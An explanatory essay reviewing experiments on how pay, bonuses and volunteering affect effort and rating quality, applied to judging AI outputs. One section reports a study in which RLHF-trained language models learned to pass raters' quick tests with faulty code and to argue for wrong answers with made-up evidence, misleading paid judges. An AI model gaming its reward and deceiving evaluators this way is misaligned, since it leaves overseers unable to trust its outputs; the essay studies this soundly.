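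In 2001 Cameron, Katherine Banko and Pierce published a new analysis of 145 studies. They still rejected the idea that rewards generally harm motivation, but they found a negative effect when the task was interesting and the reward was tangible, promised in advance and only loosely tied to how well people did. These are largely the conditions under which Deci and colleagues find harm. By then the two camps disagreed more about how to describe the results than about what they were.

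Tangible rewards reduced the free time people spent on the task by 0.34 standard deviations but barely changed the interest they reported. This is puzzling, because people who had lost their enjoyment should have said so. Perhaps some of them wanted a rest. Indranil Goswami and Oleg Urminsky (2017) followed people for longer after a temporary reward had ended and found that effort dipped immediately, then returned to its original level or higher. They attribute the dip to a wish for a break. But Deci and colleagues found that the effect in children was at least as strong a week or more after the reward as it was immediately afterwards, which is too long for a break to explain.

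Choosing to spend free time on a puzzle is also different from doing paid work well. *Intrinsic Motivation and Extrinsic Incentives Jointly Predict Performance* (Cerasoli, Nicklin and Ford, 2014) combined 183 samples from schools, workplaces and sport, covering more than 212,000 people. Intrinsic motivation better predicted how well people did a task, while incentives better predicted how much they did. Careful rating depends mostly on quality, so this suggests that a project should care whether its raters find the work interesting.

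But these are largely correlations. People tend to enjoy what they are good at, so skill could produce the link between interest and quality. Cerasoli and colleagues also found that interest predicted performance less well when rewards depended directly on performance. The reward may have weakened interest, or it may only have made bored people work as hard as everyone else.

### What pay did to the cookie ratings

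Esteves-Sorenson and Broce (2022), in *Do Monetary Incentives Undermine Performance on Intrinsically Enjoyable Tasks?*, suspected that results differed partly because of what researchers chose to measure. They reviewed more than 100 earlier tests and found none that reported all three of these outcomes: time spent on the task, amount produced and amount produced per minute.

The choice matters because the three measures can lead to different conclusions. Suppose an unpaid student solves 8 puzzles in 16 minutes, and a student who used to be paid solves 8 in 12 minutes. A researcher could report the second student's 25% less time as lost motivation, even though that student solved just as many puzzles and worked faster. Deci interpreted time in opposite ways in his own experiments. He took less time spent on puzzles as a sign of less motivation, but less time spent on headlines as a sign of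 more.

The earlier tests were also very small, typically with 15 participants, Esteves-Sorenson says in an interview in Madrian's *If You Pay a Mouse To Eat a Cookie*. Even with 15 people in each of two groups, chance typically moves the difference between them by about 0.37 standard deviations, which is larger than the effect of −0.34 that Deci and colleagues report for tangible rewards. An experiment would need about 136 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of that size. Pooling many small studies reduces the noise, but it doesn't correct the bias if researchers mainly published studies that happened to find the effect.

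For their own trial, Esteves-Sorenson and Broce recruited people to taste and evaluate cookies over two sessions. The participants believed that they were helping with market research. They had signed up for no reward except more cookies at the end, which the researchers took as proof that they enjoyed the task. Esteves-Sorenson and Broce then assigned them at random to three groups:

- **Never paid.** These people tasted and rated cookies for nothing in both sessions.
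- **Surprise withdrawal.** At the start of the first session they learned that they would earn 75 cents for each cookie they rated. At the start of the second they learned that the pay had ended.
- **Advance notice.** They knew before they began that the first session was paid and the second was not.

During the first session, people who had just learned of the 75-cent payment rated 62% more cookies than the unpaid group and worked 29% faster. In the second session, when nobody was paid, they still rated slightly more cookies than people who had never been paid, and still worked faster. They spent slightly less time on the task, but the difference was not significant. A Deci-style study that recorded only time might have reported that difference as a slight loss of motivation.

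After the surprise withdrawal, however, the ratings seemed sloppier than those of the unpaid group. Esteves-Sorenson calls this evidence suggestive, and the paper describes it as "more speculative" than the results on output, speed and quitting. She attributes the sloppiness to people losing morale or retaliating when they don't get the pay they expected. Pay did not harm performance in the group that had advance notice. If the money had spoiled people's enjoyment of tasting cookies, that group's performance should have dropped too, so a broken expectation fits the results better than crowding out does.

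A rating project could easily miss this kind of harm, because its records would show as many ratings as before, completed faster. Only an audit of the ratings would reveal the lower quality. The trial can't show whether the 62% increase in the paid session came with less accurate ratings, because a cookie has no correct score.

### Paid promoters and volunteer sellers

Huffman and Bognanno did find a drop after withdrawal, among people who were already working for a wage. A start-up had hired 39 workers at $18 an hour to promote its mobile payment service at a street festival. Their job was to persuade passers-by to register by text message. At 1 p.m. the researchers told 20 of them, chosen at random, that for the next hour only they would earn an extra $5 for each registration. The other 19 worked elsewhere on the same street and heard nothing about a bonus. The averages per worker, calculated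 from the changes that Huffman and Bognanno report, were roughly:

| Period | Bonus group | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Before the bonus | 2.8 | 3.6 |
| Bonus hour | 6.7 | 3.6 |
| First hour after | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| Second hour after | 0.5 | 2.1 |
| Third hour after | 0.4 | 1.2 |

The figures for the first hour after the bonus are double the true ones, because half of each group was on a break at any time. In the last two hours, the bonus group fell far behind. The workers knew from the start that the bonus would last an hour, so surprise cannot be the reason.

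Huffman and Bognanno found little evidence for the obvious alternative explanation, tiredness. The two groups reported similar fatigue, and workers who had signed up the most people during the bonus hour did not slow down more than the others. Asked about the later hours, 53% of the bonus group said that having had the bonus made the work less fun, but about 35% said it made the work more fun, so the average effect combines opposite reactions.

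Another possibility is that workers felt they owed the employer a certain amount of work for their wage and eased off once they had done it. Huffman and Bognanno accept that their experiment can't rule this out. Both groups averaged about 12 registrations over the afternoon, which is consistent with this explanation. But the bonus group had started more slowly, perhaps because of the part of the street it worked on, so the bonus, which cost about $33 a worker, probably still brought some extra registrations.

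The sample is small, and the bonus group's drop looks much larger than the other group's only in percentage terms. In the final hour, both groups were about 2.4 registrations below their own starting level, but the bonus group had started lower and had almost reached zero. The experiment also provides very little evidence about care, because workers had few details to give about the product, so a good sales pitch hardly differed from a bad one.

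In *A Field Experiment on Incentives for Prosocial Tasks*, Ashraf, Bandiera and Jack studied hairdressers and barbers whom a public health organisation in Zambia recruited to sell condoms and promote HIV prevention. The researchers randomly assigned them to a standard volunteer contract, a small financial reward, a large financial reward or public recognition. Recognition produced the most effort. Neither payment had a significant effect on sales, and the researchers found no sign that money crowded out commitment to the cause.

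That result is evidence against the idea that pay generally reduces people's motivation to help, and particularly against the prediction that a small payment works less well than none. But the money did not significantly increase sales either, so the result gives a project little reason to pay its volunteers. Selling also differs from rating because a sale is much easier to verify than careful checking.

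### Which claim survives

The claim that pay harms performance while people are receiving it has the least support. When pay was more than a token amount, people rated more cookies, collected more registrations and pressed more keys. Where researchers could count correct answers, as in Haifa and Toulouse, larger payments left accuracy the same or higher. The main exception is the children's drawings, which received lower marks. Pay may still weaken people's interest while they receive it, but if so, the incentive to earn money more than offsets the effect on performance.

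Tiny payments may do harm, but experiments don't show this consistently. The original results were marginal and came largely from people who hardly tried, and experiments in Toulouse, in Zambia and with thousands of online workers did not find the effect. Harm is most plausible when people see the task as a favour and the payment makes it look like a badly paid job. A volunteer project considering three cents an answer should probably pay either nothing or a proper rate. A company that already pays its raters has little reason to worry about adding a small bonus.

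The best-supported claim is that withdrawing a reward does harm, although the evidence supports a narrower version than Deci first proposed. People who have worked for a promised reward on an interesting task often do less of it when the reward ends. They may enjoy the task less, but they may also want a break, feel they have done enough or resent the missing pay. The cookie trial shows that the drop is not inevitable, and it suggests that a surprise can affect quality even when output does not fall. A project that has to stop paying should therefore announce the end date before the work begins. It should also audit the unpaid ratings that follow, because the festival workers slowed down despite having plenty of notice.

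## Does higher pay buy better judgment?

In 2009 Winter Mason and Duncan Watts tested whether higher pay makes people work more carefully. They gave workers on Mechanical Turk shuffled sets of traffic-camera photographs, taken two seconds apart, and paid them between 1 and 10 cents for each set they put back in order. In The Penn Gazette, Watts calls this "actually quite difficult" when the traffic is slow. Better-paid workers sorted more sets, but no more accurately.

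Yin, Chen and Sun (2013), in *The Effects of Performance-Contingent Financial Incentives in Online Labor Markets*, find this unsurprising. By their account, the workers were on a piece rate, so they earned most by doing each set just well enough to pass. (The Penn Gazette mentions a bonus for accuracy, which would make the result harder to explain.)

Mason and Watts had a different explanation, *anchoring*, which is the tendency to lean on the first number one sees. When they asked workers afterwards what the job was worth, people named a higher figure than they had received, and the figure rose with their pay. A worker paid 10 cents therefore felt no better paid than one paid 1 cent, and had no more reason to try harder.

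The payment method mattered more than the amount. In a second experiment, a quota produced better work at lower cost than an equivalent piece rate. Under a quota, workers earn nothing until they finish a set amount of work. A company could pay raters by the batch in the same way, but it would also pay raters who only skimmed the batch.

### Raising and cutting a bonus

Yin and colleagues made pay depend on quality. They gave each worker two tasks in a row, either clicking buttons or spotting five differences between two pictures. Each task paid 1 cent, plus a bonus of 4, 8, 16 or 32 cents for finding all five differences or making more than 400 correct clicks in three minutes. When both tasks carried the same bonus, its size had no detectable effect. People offered 32 cents found about as many differences as people offered 4 cents, and spent about as long looking.

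Bonus size did matter when it changed between the two tasks. Workers whose bonus rose from 4 to 32 cents improved by 0.3 differences more than workers who stayed at 4 cents. Workers whose bonus fell from 32 to 4 cents did worse than those who stayed at 4 cents, by 0.62 differences. Both of these last two groups were offered the same bonus on the second task, so disappointment must have caused the drop, as it seems to have in the cookie trial. A platform that starts a project with generous bonuses and then cuts them may get less careful work than if it had paid the low rate all along.

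The true effect is probably smaller, because Yin and colleagues dropped about a fifth of their workers for failing to recall whether the bonus had risen, fallen or stayed the same. Their experiment also had no group without a bonus, so it can't show whether offering one was better than not.

### What an extra dollar bought in proofreading

Ho, Suri and colleagues (2015), in *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork*, did include such a group. They paid 1,000 Mechanical Turk workers $0.50 each to proofread an article of 500 to 700 words, in which they had planted 20 spelling mistakes. After the workers accepted the job, each was randomly given one of three offers: no bonus, an extra $1 for everyone, or an extra $1 for finding at least 75% of the mistakes that other workers found. Ho and colleagues also promised half of the workers the base payment for finding a single mistake, which practically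 guaranteed it because the first mistake came before line 3.

Among workers without the guarantee, those who could earn the performance bonus found 1.3 more typos on average than those with no bonus, an increase in recall of about 6.5 percentage points. The unconditional dollar also added 1.3 typos, but workers in that group received $1.50 each, while those in the performance group received $0.97 on average because just under half of them earned the bonus. Each additional typo therefore cost about 36 cents with the performance bonus and 77 cents with the unconditional one. Ho and colleagues counted only real typos, so workers who also listed correct words as mistakes would not have scored lower.

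Guaranteeing workers their 50 cents made them less careful. With no bonus on offer, workers with the guarantee found 1.5 fewer typos than workers without it. Among those who received the unconditional dollar, the guarantee reduced the number of typos found by 1.3. It made no significant difference among workers who were trying for the performance bonus.

Ho and colleagues think this happened because an employer on Mechanical Turk can reject a worker's submission. The worker then receives nothing and their approval rating falls, which can shut them out of later jobs. A worker could therefore lose even a flat payment by doing badly. But the promise may also have led workers to think the employer didn't expect much, and Ho and colleagues accept that there could be other explanations.

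Fear of rejection would also explain why the unconditional dollar helped, since workers with $1.50 at stake had more to lose. Or people may have worked harder out of gratitude for a pleasant surprise. An earlier study by Duncan Gilchrist, Michael Luca and Deepak Malhotra found that people hired at $3 an hour did better work after an unexpected rise to $4 than people promised $4 from the start.

In a second task, Ho and colleagues asked workers whether the images in each of 20 pairs were identical. They first paid people 5 cents to join a contact list and then randomly assigned 800 of them to different offers, because most people would have chosen the better-paid job if two rates had been advertised side by side. Workers who knew from the start that they would earn $1.50 did about as well as workers who expected $0.50 and then learned of an extra dollar. Both groups did better than workers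 who earned only $0.50, so gratitude for a surprise can't explain the improvement, at least in a job lasting about nine minutes. Workers offered a $1 bonus for getting at least 80% of the pairs right gave the most correct answers.

These results may overstate how well flat pay would work in most rating jobs. Ho and colleagues let each person do a task only once, so a worker could not respond to higher pay by rushing through more articles. Workers in the traffic-photo experiment could rush through more work, and so can a rater who is paid per comparison and has thousands waiting.

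### How large and how hard to earn

In another round of proofreading, Ho and colleagues varied the terms of the bonus. A 5-cent bonus for finding 75% of the typos had little or no effect, which suggests that a small bonus is mostly a waste of money. Across all the amounts they tried, up to $1, each extra dollar was associated with 1.4 more typos found, and most of the gain came before the bonus reached its maximum.

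Within limits, the target mattered less than the size of the bonus. Workers offered a $1 bonus found 1.2 more typos when they had to find 75% of the typos others found to earn it, and 1.1 more when they had to find 25%, although the second increase fell short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. A target of 100% produced no significant improvement, perhaps because some workers thought they had no chance and gave up.

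Workers offered a bonus for finding "25%" of the typos in an article found 1.9 more than workers offered one for finding "5 typos". The two targets were almost the same: each article contained 20 typos, so the 25% target required at most five. Workers with the five-typo target apparently did slightly worse than workers with no bonus. They did not stop reading earlier, so they may have read less closely once they knew they had found enough. An employer who tells raters exactly how many errors earn the bonus risks having them find few beyond that number.

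### Why earlier studies disagreed

Before 2015, some studies had found that bonuses improved online work, and others that they made no difference. Ho and colleagues argue that most of the disagreement came from the size of the bonuses. Aaron Shaw, John Horton and Daniel Chen had seen little effect from performance bonuses, but they offered only 3 cents on top of 30 cents. Yin and colleagues had found that bonus size had no effect, but even their smallest bonus was four times the base payment and might already have drawn out all the effort workers were willing to give.

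Ho and colleagues suggest that flat pay improved their results but not Mason and Watts's because of what workers believed about how good their work had to be. Earlier studies had often used tasks that people did well even for low pay, or had given instructions that made clear what counted as acceptable. A proofreader who doesn't know how many typos are enough to find has a reason to keep looking when more money is at stake.

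They put this into a formula. A worker chooses the level of quality *q* that makes this expression as large as possible:

U(q) = p × Pr(base | q) + b × Pr(bonus | q) − c(q)

Here *p* is the base payment and *b* the bonus. The two probabilities are the worker's own estimates of how likely work of quality *q* is to earn each payment, and *c(q)* is the cost of the effort. The cost can be negative for someone who enjoys the task or takes pride in doing it well.

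Suppose a worker thinks that skimming gives a 75% chance of receiving the base payment and a 10% chance of a bonus, while careful work gives 100% and 60%. If careful work takes an additional 30 cents' worth of effort, the worker's choices are as follows:

| Offer | Extra pay expected from being careful | Worker's choice |
|---|---|---|
| $0.50, guaranteed | 0 cents | Skim |
| $0.50 | 12.5 cents | Skim |
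| $0.50 plus a 5-cent bonus for quality | 15 cents | Skim |
| $1.50 | 37.5 cents | Be careful |
| $0.50 plus a $1 bonus for quality | 62.5 cents | Be careful |

This matches the main findings from the proofreading experiments. In the standard economic model, by contrast, increasing the base payment would not make the worker more careful, because the worker is certain to receive it.

The same logic could apply to raters on an hourly wage. If they believe bad work could get them removed from a project, a higher wage gives them more to lose. The wage would have no such effect if they thought nobody checked their work.

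The formula excludes crowding out because the cost of effort does not depend on pay. Ho and colleagues could explain their results without crowding out, but they studied people who came to the site to earn money. A volunteer's enjoyment would be part of *c(q)*, so if payment reduced that enjoyment, the cost of careful work would rise.

### When trying harder doesn't help

Bonuses had almost no effect on two other tasks. In one, 220 workers transcribed two handwritten passages, and some could earn a $1 bonus for getting 90% of the words right. Workers without a bonus already averaged 95.2%, so there was little room to improve. On the harder passage, accuracy was 92.3% without a bonus and 93.5% with one, a difference that was not quite statistically significant.

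In the other task, Ho and colleagues asked 400 workers to transcribe ten short recordings of people with heavy accents. Workers without a bonus got 75.4% of the words right, which left plenty of room for improvement. Three other groups could earn $1 for reaching 80%, 85% or 90%, but none did significantly better. Listening again does not help much if the listener can't make out the accent.

Trying harder gives better answers in *effort-responsive tasks* such as proofreading, but apparently not in transcribing unfamiliar accents. The idea came from a review by Colin Camerer and Robin Hogarth of 74 studies, mostly laboratory experiments, on payment and performance. Ho and colleagues turned it into a test that an employer can run before paying bonuses. The employer gives the task to a few people at a fixed rate and plots the quality of their work against the time they took. Each extra minute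 was associated with 0.42 more typos found in proofreading and 0.17 more correct pairs in the image task. Time and quality had no significant relationship in handwriting or transcription.

The test is easy to run, but it can mislead in either direction because it compares different people. Skilled workers may be both fast and accurate, which would hide the benefit of spending longer. Conscientious workers may take longer and also be better spellers, which would exaggerate it. An employer could get a more reliable answer by asking a randomly chosen group of workers to go over their work a second time. The evidence here that bonuses help on tasks where effort improves results also comes from only four tasks, although Camerer and Hogarth's review supports the same conclusion.

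### A month's income for the right answer

People might overcome harder problems if much more than a dollar depended on it. Enke, Gneezy and colleagues tested this in *Cognitive Biases* with 1,236 university students in Nairobi. They randomly offered students a bonus of either $1.30 or $130 for a correct answer, and $130 was more than the typical student's monthly income.

They chose problems that people reliably get wrong. The simplest came from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which the first answer that comes to mind is wrong. For example, a bat and a ball cost 110 shillings together, and the bat costs 100 shillings more than the ball. Most people think the ball costs 10 shillings, but it costs 5.

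Other problems asked students to combine a test result with a *base rate*, the share of people who have a condition to begin with. For example, 1% of women screened at age 40 have breast cancer, the test detects 80% of cancers, and it wrongly gives a positive result to 9.6% of healthy women. The chance that a woman with a positive result has cancer is

(0.01 × 0.8) / (0.01 × 0.8 + 0.99 × 0.096) ≈ 7.8%

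People usually give a much higher figure because they overlook how rare the disease is. In a third kind of problem, people had to work out which of four cards they must turn over to check a rule.

Students who could win $130 spent 39% longer on the problems than those who could win $1.30, but they barely gave better answers:

| Problem | Correct with a $1.30 bonus | Correct with a $130 bonus |
|---|---|---|
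| Cognitive Reflection Test | 38% | 48% |
| Base rates, stated as percentages | 11% | 8% |
| Base rates, stated as numbers of people | 25% | 33% |
| Cards with numbers and colours | 19% | 14% |
| Cards about the legal drinking age | 59% | 62% |

Only the improvement on the Cognitive Reflection Test was statistically significant. The larger bonus did not reduce anchoring when students estimated quantities after seeing an irrelevant number. Enke and colleagues could rule out an improvement of more than 3 or 4 percentage points on the two most abstract problems, but their estimates for the more familiar versions are less precise, and the true gain there might be as large as 18 points.

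Enke and colleagues also gave every student an earlier set of problems with no bonus. The students spent about as long on these as on the problems with $1.30 at stake, and scored only slightly lower. This comparison is weaker because the unpaid problems always came first.

The results fit the idea of an effort-responsive task. Anyone who doubts their first answer to the bat-and-ball problem can check it in seconds, since a ball at 10 and a bat at 110 add up to 120. Doubting an answer to the cancer problem helps less if you don't know how to combine the figures. Across all the problems, an extra minute of thought was associated with only about a one-percentage-point higher chance of being right. The students may have sensed this, because those with $130 at stake were no more confident in their answers.

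Experts overestimated how much the bonuses would help. Enke and colleagues asked 68 researchers and Harvard students familiar with experimental economics to predict the results. On average, they predicted that the small bonus would improve performance by about 25% and the large one by another 25%. Managers of rating projects could easily overestimate the effect of pay too.

### Which judgments of AI respond to effort?

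Checking facts in an AI-written report against its sources is much like proofreading, because raters who follow more of the citations will probably find more errors. Running a program on more test cases is similar. A quality bonus is likely to help in this kind of work, as long as it's large enough for raters to notice and the employer can measure what they find.

Some judgments are too easy for a bonus to improve. Most raters can easily tell whether a chatbot answered in the right language. Others depend on knowledge that the rater lacks. A person who has never studied pharmacology may spend an hour on two answers about drug interactions and still choose the wrong one. Paying that person more would probably increase the time they spend but not their accuracy.

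A company can still pay for better judgments of this kind by hiring an expert such as a pharmacist. The experiments by Ho and colleagues and by Enke and colleagues deliberately prevented pay from changing who took part, so their results aren't evidence against the high rates that AI companies offer lawyers and scientists. Higher pay might even improve transcription if it attracted people who knew the speakers' accents.

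Questions of taste are harder to classify. A rater who reads two poems closely may reach a more settled preference than one who skims them, but without a correct answer, an employer can't measure the improvement or decide who has earned a bonus.

### Paid raters against persuasive answers

The language model itself can make a judgment harder. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) paid people to judge answers that two small language models gave before and after RLHF training. The first model answered questions about long passages. Its 35 judges, hired through the freelance site Upwork, were mostly teachers, writers, editors or students. They had three minutes for each answer and earned $3 for a correct judgment or $1.50 for a wrong one.

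The second model wrote programs, and ten students with experience in Python had ten minutes to decide whether each one worked. They also said how confident they were. A correct judgment with full confidence paid $9, and a wrong one paid $1. At 75% confidence, a correct judgment paid $4 and a wrong one $2. Anyone who was unsure received $2.

RLHF barely improved the models' accuracy, but it made their mistakes harder to catch. When raters judged programs, their error rate rose from 31% to 46%, and the share of wrong programs they accepted rose from 30% to 48%. On the reading questions, their error rate rose from 41% to 48% after one version of RLHF and from 43% to 59% after another.

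The raters put in at least as much effort after the model's training as before. On the reading questions, they used the full three minutes in both cases. On the programs, they spent slightly longer on the trained model's work (558 seconds instead of 540) and wrote slightly more tests. But the trained model's faulty programs often passed all of those tests, and its arguments for wrong answers were more consistent and contained more convincing made-up evidence.

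The reward used in training was part of the cause. In a pilot study, Wen and colleagues noticed that raters usually tried only two or three simple tests on each program, so during training they rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests available, as a stand-in for human approval. The model learned to pass quick checks instead of writing correct programs. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness instead, the model gave more correct answers and misled people far less often when it was wrong. A bonus that persuaded raters to write harder tests before training might therefore help more than one that made them try harder afterwards.

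The study offered a bonus for every correct judgment, so it can't show how much the bonus helped, only that persuasive mistakes still misled raters who were offered one. The bonus for judging programs also encouraged raters to overstate their confidence. A rater who was guessing could expect $5 by claiming full confidence, $3 by claiming 75% and only $2 by admitting to being unsure. Wen and colleagues wanted to discourage noncommittal answers, and they warn readers not to treat the stated confidence as a true probability.

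The study also leaves open whether more effort would have helped. Groups of three to five people with no time limit produced the correct answers to the reading questions, so careful readers could work them out. But the average passage was about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) long, which takes most people around 15 minutes to read. The paid raters had three minutes, and a larger bonus would not have given them more time.

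## Do volunteers judge more carefully than paid workers?

Volunteers have no financial reason to hurry, so a project might expect them to judge more carefully than paid workers. If they do, it may be because people who volunteer know or care more about the subject than people who do the same task for money. Or an appeal to altruism may make almost anyone more careful, including paid workers. A company choosing raters needs to know which explanation is right, because if the difference comes only from who volunteers, telling paid raters that their work helps the world won't make them judge like volunteers.

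### Looking for planets

On the website Planet Hunters, volunteers search data from a space telescope for planets around distant stars. In *Volunteering vs. Work for Pay* (2013), Mao, Kamar and colleagues paid Mechanical Turk workers to do the same task. Each item was a graph of one star's brightness over about 35 days. When a planet passes in front of its star, the brightness dips for a few hours or days, and the worker draws a box around the dip. Many stars also flicker, so it is easy to miss a dip or mistake a flicker for one.

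The researchers needed graphs with known answers, so they mixed 250 in which astronomers had inserted artificial dips with 750 that had no known planets. Volunteers had already reviewed all 1,000.

Mao and colleagues randomly assigned the paid workers to be paid by time, by graph completed or by dip marked. Accuracy did not affect anyone's pay. In a pilot, they set the rates so that each group would earn $4.80 an hour if it behaved like the volunteers. The workers were much faster than the volunteers, and those paid per mark also made many more marks. That group earned almost $11 an hour on average, and some of its members earned more than $30. For a second experiment with 356 new workers, the researchers cut the rates per graph and per mark so that hourly earnings were roughly equal across the three groups.

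| Group | Pay | Seconds per graph | Marks per graph | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteers | None | About 50 | 1.25 | 0.656 | 0.518 |
| Paid by time | 8 cents a minute | 35 | 1.35 | 0.713 | 0.497 |
| Paid per graph | 3.31 cents | 21 | 1.38 | 0.660 | 0.454 |
| Paid per mark | 1.97 cents | 28 | 1.90 | 0.635 | 0.485 |

Volunteers found the largest share of the dips, while the marks made by workers paid by time were most often correct. The F-score, which is twice the product of these two measures divided by their sum, was 0.59 for workers paid by time, 0.58 for volunteers, 0.55 for workers paid per mark and 0.54 for those paid per graph. Volunteers therefore did about as well as the best-performing paid group. They took 50 seconds per graph, but the volunteer website may have asked them extra questions, so this is not good evidence that they looked longer.

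### What each pay unit bought

Workers paid per mark drew 41% more boxes than workers paid by time, but they didn't find a larger share of the dips. Some may have padded their work, since a wrong box earned as much as a right one. But the system allowed eight boxes per graph and these workers drew fewer than two on average, so most were not simply collecting money. Mao and colleagues suggest that an honest worker may "see" more dips when each one pays. At two cents a box, a worker who is unsure about a wobble in the graph has a reason to mark it. The experiment can't distinguish this from deliberate padding, because nobody asked the workers which boxes they believed in.

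The same thing could happen to a red-teamer paid for each dangerous answer they elicit, or to a reviewer paid for each error they find in an AI-written report. Both often have to decide whether a borderline case counts.

Workers paid per graph were the fastest and missed the most dips, which fits the theory that a piece rate favours fast raters. Workers paid for their time took 62% longer on each graph. They were idle for 15% of their time, compared with 10% in the other two groups, and the system ended a session after three minutes without activity. Their judgments were better but cost more, at about 4.6 cents a graph, compared with 3.7 cents with payment per mark and 3.3 cents with payment per graph. An employer could therefore gain some accuracy by changing the unit of pay, without recruiting volunteers.

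Volunteers had an advantage mainly on hard graphs, where the dip in the star's brightness was barely deeper than its ordinary flicker. On the hardest graphs, a larger share of their marks were correct than among workers paid per graph or per mark, and their recall fell less as the graphs got harder. On the easiest graphs, a smaller share of their marks were correct than among workers paid by time or per graph.

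Knowledge could explain this pattern better than altruism. Many Planet Hunters volunteers visit only once, and they may have made the mistakes on easy graphs. The project also has a core of amateur astronomers, some of whom write their own software to analyse the data. They had probably learned to tell a shallow dip from a flicker, while the paid workers had only a short tutorial.

The comparison between volunteers and paid workers is much weaker than the comparison among pay units, because researchers can't randomly assign people to volunteer. The two groups used different interfaces and tutorials. The researchers had also removed graphs that seemed especially confusing, judging by the volunteers' earlier results, which may have made the volunteers look slightly better.

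The paid workers weren't interested only in money either. One of the most common reasons they gave for stopping was doubt about the quality of their work. Some feared that the employer would reject it and damage their approval rating, but others said they didn't want to hand over bad data. Very few mentioned reaching an earnings target.

### When volunteers knew the subject

Volunteers did far better than paid workers in two projects where many of the volunteers had a connection to the subject. Healthy Gulf, an environmental group, asked people whether aerial photographs of the Louisiana coast showed signs of wetland loss or restoration, such as shoreline erosion. *Performance of Paid and Volunteer Image Labeling in Citizen Science* (Gandhi, Spatharioti et al., 2022) compared the majority votes of 835 volunteers and 156 Mechanical Turk workers with experts' answers. The volunteers' majority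 was right on 89.6% of the images and the paid workers' on 70.4%. Answering "no" every time would have been right on 67.1%, only slightly less often than the paid workers' majority.

The volunteers had cast about 48 votes per image and the paid workers only five. But when the researchers drew random samples of the volunteers' votes that were just as small, accuracy fell only to 86.5%, so the number of votes explains little of the accuracy gap. The way the workers were paid may explain more. Each received $1.30 regardless of how many images they labelled or how well, so they had no financial reason to be careful. They still labelled roughly 100 images each rather than just taking the fee and leaving.

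The volunteers also came through environmental and citizen-science networks, and the task required them to spot subtle patterns. Most of them took part months before the paid workers, and the website's look changed in between. For reasons like these, Gandhi and colleagues describe the difference but do not test it statistically.

On a second set of photographs, experts judged only the images on which the two groups disagreed. They sided with the volunteers 74.6% of the time, but answering "no" to all of these images would have been right 75.9% of the time.

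*An investigation of unpaid crowdsourcing* (Borromeo and Toyama, 2016) found an even larger gap when people were asked to find the titles, authors and dates of 70 research papers. Unpaid participants were 90% accurate and paid workers 27%. But the unpaid participants were the students and professor of the laboratory that wanted the list, so they would benefit from it. They could also read Japanese, the language of a third of the papers. Language doesn't explain the whole gap, because a worker who got every Japanese paper wrong could still have scored 67%. About a fifth of the paid workers' answers were random or showed no attempt to answer the question.

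Borromeo and Toyama's other task needed no special knowledge. People marked 418 student comments about a mathematics professor as positive, negative or neutral. Volunteers, recruited through social media and personal emails, were 76.3% accurate, and paid workers were 76.1% accurate. This result is closer to the general pattern that *Comparing Generic and Community-Situated Crowdsourcing for Data Validation* (2020) describes in its summary of earlier research, in which volunteers' answers are often as reliable as those of paid workers, but volunteers take longer and more often leave tasks unfinished.

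### When volunteers were passing by

Volunteers with less connection to the work can do worse than paid workers. In *Validity of Online Screening for Autism*, Washington, Kalantarian and colleagues (2019) asked people to watch ten short videos of young children and say whether each child had autism. Half of the children did, so guessing would get about five right. Paid workers averaged 7.5, and volunteers from social media and neighbourhood websites averaged 6.7.

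These groups differed in more than payment. The study admitted paid workers only if employers had approved more than 98% of their previous tasks. The paid workers also had to describe what the parent and child were doing in each video, and the researchers discarded the answers of anyone whose descriptions made no sense. The volunteers only had to click one of two buttons. The screening and the small writing task may have produced the whole difference between the groups' judgments.

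Casual volunteers also did worse at marking particles in electron microscope images, according to *Exploring applications of crowdsourcing to cryo-EM*. Many submitted an image after marking few particles or none, so individual volunteers had lower recall than the paid workers who had tested the task. The project gave every image to five volunteers and kept all their marks, which brought the combined F-score to about the level of the paid data. Combining marks this way works when the usual mistake is to leave something out, because one person marks what another missed. It would help less with comparisons between chatbot answers, where a careless rater clicks at random.

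Low-effort volunteers may leave sooner than low-effort paid workers. *Quizz* (2015) found that weak players tended to drop out of an unpaid quiz, while weak paid workers kept submitting answers. If the same is true of rating, an unpaid project will lose some of its worst raters on its own, while a paid project will have to find and remove them.

A project also cannot assume that a volunteer with the right background will be accurate. *Maximizing human effort for analyzing scientific images* studied volunteers who labelled photographs of dried plants and found large differences between individuals. Among those who did the work in person, neither career level nor previous botanical expertise significantly predicted accuracy, although expertise came close to significance. The amateur astronomers may well have known more than the paid workers, but a project that recruits enthusiasts to check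 an AI system's answers still has to test each one's accuracy.

### Telling paid workers what the work is for

An experimenter can't make someone a volunteer, but can give otherwise identical workers different reasons to do a job. Chandler and Kapelner (2012), in *Breaking Monotony with Meaning*, hired 2,471 Mechanical Turk workers in the United States and India to click on cells in medical images. The workers didn't know they were in an experiment. After they accepted the job, each received one of three introductions at random:

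- **A purpose.** The researchers thanked these workers and explained that they would be marking tumour cells, because cancer researchers had more images than they could label themselves.
- **No purpose.** These workers learned only how to mark "objects of interest".
- **Discarded work.** These workers received the same bare instructions, with a warning that nobody would keep their labels.

Everyone earned 10 cents for the first image, 9 cents for the second and so on, down to 2 cents, and could stop after any image. Each image contained 90 cells and took about five minutes.

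| Result | Discarded work | No purpose | A purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled at least one image | 72.3% | 76.2% | 80.6% |
| Labelled five or more | 34.3% | 37.1% | 45.6% |
| Cells marked within two pixels of the centre | 61.4% | 65.1% | 67.6% |
| Average earnings per hour | $1.49 | $1.41 | $1.34 |

Giving workers a purpose clearly led them to do more work for less pay. The effect on accuracy is less clear than it appears in the table, because the accuracy figures give each worker equal weight, whether they labelled one image or 50. When Chandler and Kapelner gave each image equal weight and allowed for the worker's country, a purpose improved accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points, which was not significant. Warning workers that their work would be discarded reduced accuracy by 7.2 points, which was significant.

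The two calculations differ partly because the workers who labelled the most images were the least careful. Accuracy was 14 points lower after a worker's tenth image, probably because people who got that far were rushing. A good cause might therefore keep some people working after they've stopped doing it well. But even after the researchers adjusted for the number of images, the gain in accuracy was only 1.4 points. American workers, but not Indian workers, became 3.9 points more accurate when they had a purpose, although the result was only borderline significant.

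The study could measure accuracy only among people who labelled something. If the purpose kept careless workers from leaving, their labels would have hidden some improvement among the rest. More people left the group that was told its work would be discarded, and Chandler and Kapelner presume that those who left would have been the least accurate. The warning may therefore have reduced accuracy by more than the 7.2 points measured.

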